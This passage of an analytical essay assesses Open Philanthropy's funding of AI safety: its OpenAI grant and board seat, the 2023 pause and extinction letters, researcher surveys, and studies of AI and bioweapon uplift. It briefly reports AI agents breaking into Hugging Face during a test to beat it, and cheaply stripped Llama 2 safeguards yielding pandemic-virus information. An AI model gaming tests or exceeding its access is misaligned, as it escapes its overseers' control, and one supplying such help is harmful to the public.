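The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that the foundation's endorsement was the main thing it gave OpenAI in exchange for the seat. OpenAI's backers had announced $1 billion in commitments, and the foundation's $30 million was only 3% of that. He reasoned that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the foundation's visible support. In the comments below the post, he argued that if the money did matter, the foundation was enlarging an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous, and if it didn't, the foundation had used its reputation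 to support OpenAI.

Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody they knew had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about newcomers arriving a year later. They would see OpenAI on the foundation's list of AI safety grants, hear no criticism from the other groups the foundation funded, and mistake that silence for consensus.

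No survey shows whether newcomers reasoned this way. Some defenders of the grant accept that effective altruists who joined OpenAI sped up AI much more than the foundation's money did. They add that most of those people would have joined without the grant.

### How much OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI's non-profit never received the full $1 billion pledged to it. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports $133.2 million in donations through 2021, based on tax filings. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied between a fifth and a quarter of that total. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), which is not much more than Open Philanthropy's grant.

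The grant was also large relative to OpenAI's costs. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. A payment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that. The grant may have been even more valuable because Musk withheld his money in late 2017 during a dispute over control, and another donor, the investor Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

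These figures undermine Ben Hoffman's premise that the money was trivial, but they make the other half of his dilemma more troubling. They don't show how much the grant sped up OpenAI's work. By early 2017, OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than any charity was likely to provide.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later defended it in an online discussion. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the foundation at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already more than a year old at the time of the grant. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or that other donors would have given more. He was sceptical that the foundation had accelerated AI and hoped its involvement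 had slowed things down.

Turning to investors earlier might have weakened the non-profit's control sooner, but it might also have brought in much more money for computers. Moskovitz also argued that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the promised $1 billion, but the donors paid so little of it that it was not a dependable reserve.

A simple model shows why the other funding matters. Suppose that each $1 million spent on research has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one such result is then:

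with $100 million: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

with $130 million: 1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

In this case an extra $30 million makes a noticeable difference. If the laboratory already has $970 million, success is almost certain and the extra money adds almost nothing. The 1% figure is invented, and Moskovitz rejected this all-or-nothing picture of research. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and watched it raise money with a good story and small improvements. If investors were that easy to persuade, OpenAI could probably have replaced the grant.

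The tax filings seem to support him only in part. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) reported that the non-profit kept all its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, when OpenAI created its commercial arm. So the foundation's money did not pass directly into the company. But donations had already paid for several years of research, and investors backed the company because of the people and results that this research had produced.

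### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-documented case of safety research leading to a commercial product. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a way to teach a machine a task that is hard to define with a formula. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second program learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the machine's reward. The researchers used about 900 of these choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

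Safety researchers had a good reason to want this. A designer who writes a reward by hand may leave a loophole, as with the cleaning robot and its camera, so it may be safer to let the machine learn from people's judgements what they want.

OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model followed instructions, whereas GPT-3 tended to continue the text it was given. Later that year OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT, which became very popular. About ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot.

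This is documented, but it is conjecture that the grant caused it. The 2017 paper came out only three months after the grant, so work on it must have started before then. DeepMind, which did not depend on Open Philanthropy, shared in the research. The grant may have helped pay for the later work on language models, but general support can't be traced to a particular project.

It is also unclear how long companies would have taken to make their models follow instructions without the technique. They had a strong commercial reason to do so and would surely have found some way. If that had taken them a year longer, safety researchers would have had an extra year to work, though with cruder models to study. Defenders of this research can point out that it gave developers a practical way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and critics can answer that it made a risky product look finished.

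OpenAI also trained researchers who later worked on safety elsewhere. Christiano left in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Anthropic counts as both a benefit and a harm, because it does a great deal of safety research but also competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

### The board seat and November 2023

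Karnofsky defended the grant himself in January 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, asked him about grants that do harm. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. The grant had also given the foundation a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

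His comparison with a replacement company is about whether OpenAI should exist, which the grant did not decide. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have carried on anyway, the foundation deserves neither blame for its existence nor credit for its being better than a replacement. The grant then has to be judged on the value of the board seat.

Little is known about what Karnofsky did with his board seat. According to Moskovitz, he spoke up for safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure what he could legally share, and added that it is hard to prove what difference any director makes. The foundation had planned to ask at the end of the three years whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a positive force for safety, but outsiders have no detailed answer.

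Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of the potential conflict of interest with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, is Anthropic's president, as he noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The foundation thus lost its seat on the board because of the same personal ties that had helped bring it and OpenAI together. Those ties also made Karnofsky a less credible judge of OpenAI, since any criticism might help his wife's company and any praise might be a defence of his own grant.

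Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Some people have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. On 17 November 2023, she and three of the other five directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

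Four votes is the smallest majority on a board of six, so her vote may have been decisive. If the grant helped to put her on the board, it helped to give people worried about safety the power to dismiss the head of the leading AI company, though not to make the dismissal last, because the staff and the investor could take the company's value elsewhere. Critics see this as proof that the foundation had bought very little. That is partly hindsight, since for a few days it seemed quite possible that Altman would stay away. But the imbalance was foreseeable from 2019, when OpenAI began to depend on investors for the billions it needed.

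### Later testimony and the new OpenAI

A few months before the dismissal, OpenAI made its largest public commitment to safety. In July 2023 it promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Some defenders of the grant took this as a sign that it had paid off. But the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's total grew fourfold each year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the total four years later. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

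More former insiders testified in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, said he had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that a former safety employee and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

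Musk owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers used this testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described. The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed Musk and the charity he helped to fund, so the verdict doesn't settle whether they took enough care over safety.

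In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the plan. The Associated Press reported that the non-profit's board remained the highest authority. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake worth about $130 billion on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* described doubts about the foundation's independence and quoted the head of another foundation, who called its first round of grants, worth $40.5 million, "embarrassingly small".

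OpenAI's statements of purpose are weaker evidence. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without the need to make a financial return. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a profile that draws on filings up to 2024, gives a shorter mission that omits both phrases. But OpenAI was already using the shorter wording in March 2024, and explained in the same sentence that it meant building "safe and beneficial" AI.

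By late 2025 the company also faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide or caused harmful delusions. If the allegations are true, OpenAI failed to protect some of its users, but they are little evidence about a director who left four years earlier. The restructuring is more relevant to the grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave money to a charity and received a share in overseeing it. The charity now supervises a company in which other shareholders own almost three-quarters of the equity, and Open Philanthropy no longer has a representative on the board.

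## The 2023 open letters on pausing AI and on extinction

Within about six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, two non-profits that depend on donations published warnings about AI that made news around the world. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 grants competition, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

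Karnofsky feared in 2016 that publicity of this kind would turn AI researchers against the subject. Some prominent researchers did attack the warnings, but surveys show no sign that researchers as a whole became more dismissive.

### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories could not quickly agree. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, oversight of very large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It stressed that it was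 not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

The call for a pause went far beyond the institute's 2015 letter, which had recommended more research. The institute also used more alarming language, writing of an "out-of-control race" and asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The main demand was vague because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered that the computation used in training is a good measure of a system's power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one.

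The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

### False names and a famous donor

The institute sent the letter out under embargo, but someone shared it on social media before the institute was ready to verify signatures. Pranksters added Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule, according to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's name was especially misleading because he seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were also listed. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader pointed out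 that the entry under Xi's name misspelled "People's Republic".

Another participant in that discussion, who had helped to run an earlier petition, thought that checking emails would delay the best-known names by 6 to 48 hours. The institute introduced a check afterwards. Even a two-day delay would have done less harm than the false names, which gave reporters a second, embarrassing story and meant that LeCun, one of the field's most prominent sceptics, first had to tell people that he had not signed. He would surely have opposed the letter anyway, so the mistake probably hurt the institute's credibility more than its support.

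Reporters also asked who funded the institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". PC Gamer found that the foundation had given about €3.5 million in 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the suspicion that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor "hilarious".

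Few of the institute's critics mentioned a much larger donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A Politico article listed in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* put his 2021 gift at about $660 million. Musk's contribution that year was less than 1% of this. As in 2015, a famous donor affected the coverage out of proportion to the money he gave.

Buterin later became uneasy about what his money might support. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reported his warning that big political campaigns about AI safety could have authoritarian results or provoke a global backlash. But he had made the gift without conditions, and part of it serves as an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $5.8 million on media and outreach, and covered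 the shortfall in its income from reserves. It values the endowment because no donor can dictate its opinions, which also means that a donor who comes to think its publicity is harmful can do little except say so.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less. The people who signed its statement of 30 May 2023 agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with other large dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the institute's mistake of two months earlier.

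Altman signed this statement although he had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) observed that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced. The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it named no remedy, probability or date. People who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, and the head of a laboratory could sign without changing anything the laboratory did.

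The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* brief because, according to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on LessWrong, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

But the center's press release exaggerated what the statement said, whereas in 2015 most of the exaggeration had come from reporters. The headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", though the signatories had agreed only that both deserved priority. The release also described the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures can show only that experts are worried, not how large a risk is.

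Open Philanthropy was a major supporter of the center. In November 2022 it recommended a grant of $5.16 million and described the center's work as research and field-building (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). By April 2023, a month before the statement, it had added "advocacy" to the description and recommended another $4.03 million, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Both grants were for general support, so they can't be traced to the statement, but Open Philanthropy knew it was funding advocacy.

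Five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy recommended a final $1.87 million for the Center for AI Safety, enough for about a year. *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* does not give a reason for ending the support, so the decision isn't evidence that the foundation disliked the publicity. Its three grants to the center totaled about $11.1 million.

### The researchers who objected

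LeCun and Andrew Ng answered the pause letter in April with an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. In the discussion, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun repeated his old argument that it was very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build superintelligent systems but not clever enough to give them good objectives.

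Ng considered the letter's claims about harm sensational. He thought a pause would not work unless governments enforced it, and that government intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. In his view, a six-month pause would delay useful products and make little difference to a project he expected to take decades.

In 2016 Ng had not minded other people forming committees on AI risk, but in *Time to push back on AI pessimism* he now complained that "AI doomsayers" had "stoked widespread fear". This is close to the path from publicity to hostility that Karnofsky described. But AI companies had also gained a hugely popular product since 2016, so a pause would have cost them far more. And neither man had ever supported the cause, so the letter seems to have roused existing sceptics rather than created new ones.

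The other group of critics wanted more regulation. The letter's list of supporting research began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major about the harms of large language models. The four replied in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

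They objected that talk of future "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking artists' work without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They also argued that exaggerating what chatbots can do leads people to trust them too much and makes the software seem responsible for harms that its builders caused. They wanted a law that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produced.

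Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen risks such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that citing researchers meant only that they supported a particular sentence. The institute added that it also cared about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and had supported laws against them.

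Gebru and her colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms. It raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs and proposed legal liability for harm, but it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The institute also needlessly antagonized the researchers who wrote the first paper in its list of evidence. They rejected the letter's conclusion, and the institute could have asked them before citing their work.

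### Do warnings of extinction hide present harms?

The distraction argument spread beyond these four researchers. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, quoted its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If the argument is right, donors who fund warnings about existential risks harm other people's work on AI as well as their own cause.

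Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it with three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within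 ten years and how much impact they would have.

The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could easily be chance. Those ratings should have fallen if existential risk had crowded out other worries. In June, all four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

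One result did support the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This needs some caution, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, a few of these would appear to succeed even if the headlines had no effect at all:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

After adjusting for the number of tests, Hoes and Gilardi got a P-value of 0.051 for the drop in May, just short of significance. In June, with a larger sample, they estimated a rise of 0.11 points, and the reported figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4. A general fall as large as the one in May therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. The paper's title is firmer than its results section, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

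The participants also answered immediately after reading five headlines, which is very different from seeing months of coverage. The critics were worried about institutions as well as the public. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget may have to choose between them. The experiments are good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make ordinary people care less about present harms, but no participant had to divide money or time between the two.

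### Other evidence on messages, trust and support

An extinction warning may also achieve very little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when the subject affects people personally, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They thought people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot imagine themselves in a story about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they know the practical problem well but have an interest in recommending new campaigns.

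There is less evidence about trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used survey data to study how Americans' fear of AI relates to their trust in companies and government and to their support for regulation. Without an experiment, such data can't show whether warnings reduce trust or whether distrustful people are quicker to believe warnings. *Support for AI Development* (2024) used a daily survey of American adults and found that support for further development had fallen slightly.

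All of these studies questioned members of the public. Karnofsky was concerned about whether professors and their students would stay willing to work on safety, and public opinion is weak evidence of that.

### Did researchers turn against the subject?

AI Impacts, which counted the field's spending in its early years, also surveys AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey ran in late 2023, after both public statements. Of the respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

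According to Hoes and Gilardi, the median probability given to outcomes as bad as extinction was also 5% in an earlier survey, published in 2018. The questions differed, but these results show no sign that the 2023 warnings made researchers dismiss the risk. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and about half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

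Such surveys are poor at detecting hostility, however, because a hostile researcher can ignore the invitation. Thomas Dietterich, whose research the institute had funded in 2015, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only about 14% of those invited answered, so if the publicity had annoyed many of the others, the published percentages would not reflect it.

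A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly adapted version of the extinction question before the event began. The AI Impacts sample was surely less skewed than this one, but nobody knows by how much.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18%, according to the Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* from SMARTmania. The survey received 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of those invited responded.

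The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If 51 out of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two researchers then move from 5% to 10%, the median jumps to 10%, but the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The actual mean rose by nearly two points, which is more than in this example but may still be a modest change. A general backlash would have lowered the estimates rather than raised them.

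*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is close to what the pause letter called for. But the result can't be combined with those of the AI Impacts surveys to show a trend, because respondents to those surveys were asked for probabilities, not what should be done. Someone may want a slowdown because of lost jobs or hacking and still think extinction very unlikely.

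### The warnings of 2026

The most prominent warnings of 2026 came from inside AI companies. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, supported him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance of extinction, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

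The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary at the top changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cut the period by more than half.

These are also the opinions of people who chose to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania reported that Palisade conceded it had found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

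Other scientists still objected. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought predictions of extinction were unscientific because nobody could prove or disprove them. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could easily produce a deadly virus. He told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the temperature and the order of each step have to be right, and that if one piece is out of place "the whole thing collapses". His objection is more specific than those of 2015, and laboratory evidence could partly test it, but it applies to only one route to catastrophe.

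### Messages or machines?

Bengio has given the clearest account of why a leading researcher changed his mind. In his case, at least, the change came from using an AI system, after eight years of warnings had not been enough. He had signed the institute's mild letter in 2015. In a later post, he recalled that he thought it good that some people studied AI safety but was content to carry on with his own research. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and began to think that the best systems had largely mastered language. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier.

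The timing of the revival in 2026 also suggests that events mattered more than campaigns. According to the Greek site Insider.gr, a Bloomberg analysis said that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Campaigns continued in that period. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it would be safe. That call has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the same year. Yet Bloomberg thought the public mood changed only in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. About 700 agents had taken part, mainly to find out how the test worked and how to beat it.

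The companies' behaviour fits this too. Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the extinction statement in 2023, and their laboratories kept building more powerful systems. The pause letter did not slow the industry either, as The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* noted. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed.

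The 2023 warnings had more effect on politicians. By that autumn, existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and in November the British government held an AI safety summit. ChatGPT would probably have drawn politicians' attention to AI without any letter, but a chatbot that writes essays does not by itself suggest that AI could cause extinction. The public statements gave politicians a list of respected names to cite when they raised that risk.

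The warnings may also have affected how people understood the break-in. Without them, newspapers might have treated it as an ordinary hacking story. This is hard to test, because the incident, the new models and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months. AI Impacts could ask the same question again and compare the answers with those it collected in December 2024, before the break-in. That would measure how much researchers' estimates had moved, though only among the small share who reply.

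## Funded studies of AI and biological weapons

People who warn of extinction from AI often say a terrorist might use an AI model to make a biological weapon. Researchers can test part of this fear by measuring whether a chatbot helps people plan or carry out laboratory work. Open Philanthropy paid for one of the first such studies. The paper proposed a new law, although the experiment could not show whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. Later studies had better designs and found little or no measurable effect, but they were small and tested models that are now out of date.

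Researchers want to measure "uplift", which is how much more people achieve with an AI model than with the internet alone. Suppose that 6 out of 10 volunteers complete a task with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has tripled the success rate if only 2 out of 10 similar people complete the task with a search engine, but it has added nothing if 6 do. A study therefore needs a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model, and it should assign participants to the two groups at random.

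### A hackathon with no search-engine group

The Open Philanthropy study was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). It was about publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, so the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards. The researchers recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Most of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

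The participants had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because people today have some immunity to it, so it would probably not spread. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had Meta's safeguards, and outside developers had retrained the other to answer anything. The organisers told participants to openly state their pretended malicious purpose, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely.

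The version with safeguards nearly always refused, while the version without them nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information, though one came very close. The researchers then found that the version without safeguards could supply each missing piece if asked the right question. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, whereas training the model from scratch would have cost millions. This is good evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model.

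Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic viruses and other biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for any resulting catastrophes and be required to insure against them.

But the experiment compared two versions of one model and had no group that used only the internet. Participants could search the web while they questioned the chatbots. The researchers had worked out the possible routes to the virus from online sources and scientific papers, so an expert could find the information without Llama 2. The study did not test how much of it the participants could have found by searching. An internet-only group of 17 would have taken at most 51 hours of volunteers' time, though a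 group that small would have revealed only a large difference.

The researchers anticipated this objection. They claimed only that models make information quicker to find and easier to understand, which might encourage someone to try, not that models provide information people can't get elsewhere. They also conceded that current models were arguably not yet too dangerous to release. Their main claim was a forecast about future models, and the hackathon adds little evidence for it. The results would not persuade anyone who doubted that chatbots would become expert tutors, and those who expected it already had reason to worry.

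### Many citations, one experiment

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thought this study was part of a pattern. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed all the citations about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish. The writer looked for evidence that AI models provide help people can't easily get elsewhere, and for evidence that a lack of information, rather than of materials or practical skill, stops people from making biological weapons.

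Some citations were to Anthropic, which had summarised more than 150 hours of testing by biosecurity experts without publishing the data. Another was to an essay by Jonas Sandbrink, who had left open how much better language models were than search engines. The only experiment that tested the danger directly was reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Llama 2 study. They had three groups of students without graduate training in science ask chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but had no group use only a search engine for comparison. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless cited the experiment in a paper predicting that AI would make more people able to commit bioterrorism.

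Open Philanthropy had funded most of these groups. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the experiment's authors worked, at least $5 million to GovAI, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and $77,000 to Sandbrink. 1a3orn considered two explanations. The foundation might have funded honest research that happened to lack comparison groups, and policy writers then misrepresented it. Or it might have wanted research to cite in support of a ban on open models that it already favoured.

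The citations led back to one experiment, so the critics' term for this, "circular citation," is not quite accurate. A legislator who saw several institutions make the same claim could reasonably have taken this for independent confirmation, but the only public experimental evidence came from one team's work with a few groups of students.

Politico reported similar complaints at the end of 2023 in Brendan Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, said a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers contained "stuff that you can literally Google". A researcher in Washington, who asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding, complained that people had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft, no longer wanted to call his subject "AI safety" because it was "a tainted word now".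 He blamed effective altruism's dominance of the field and did not mention the biological studies.

The most specific complaint came from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University. She said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on global catastrophic risks to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had worried about this kind of incentive in 2016. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant. Both accounts could be true, because the center could have emphasised such threats more once money was available, but Connell's is one person's recollection.

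### The authors and the foundation reply

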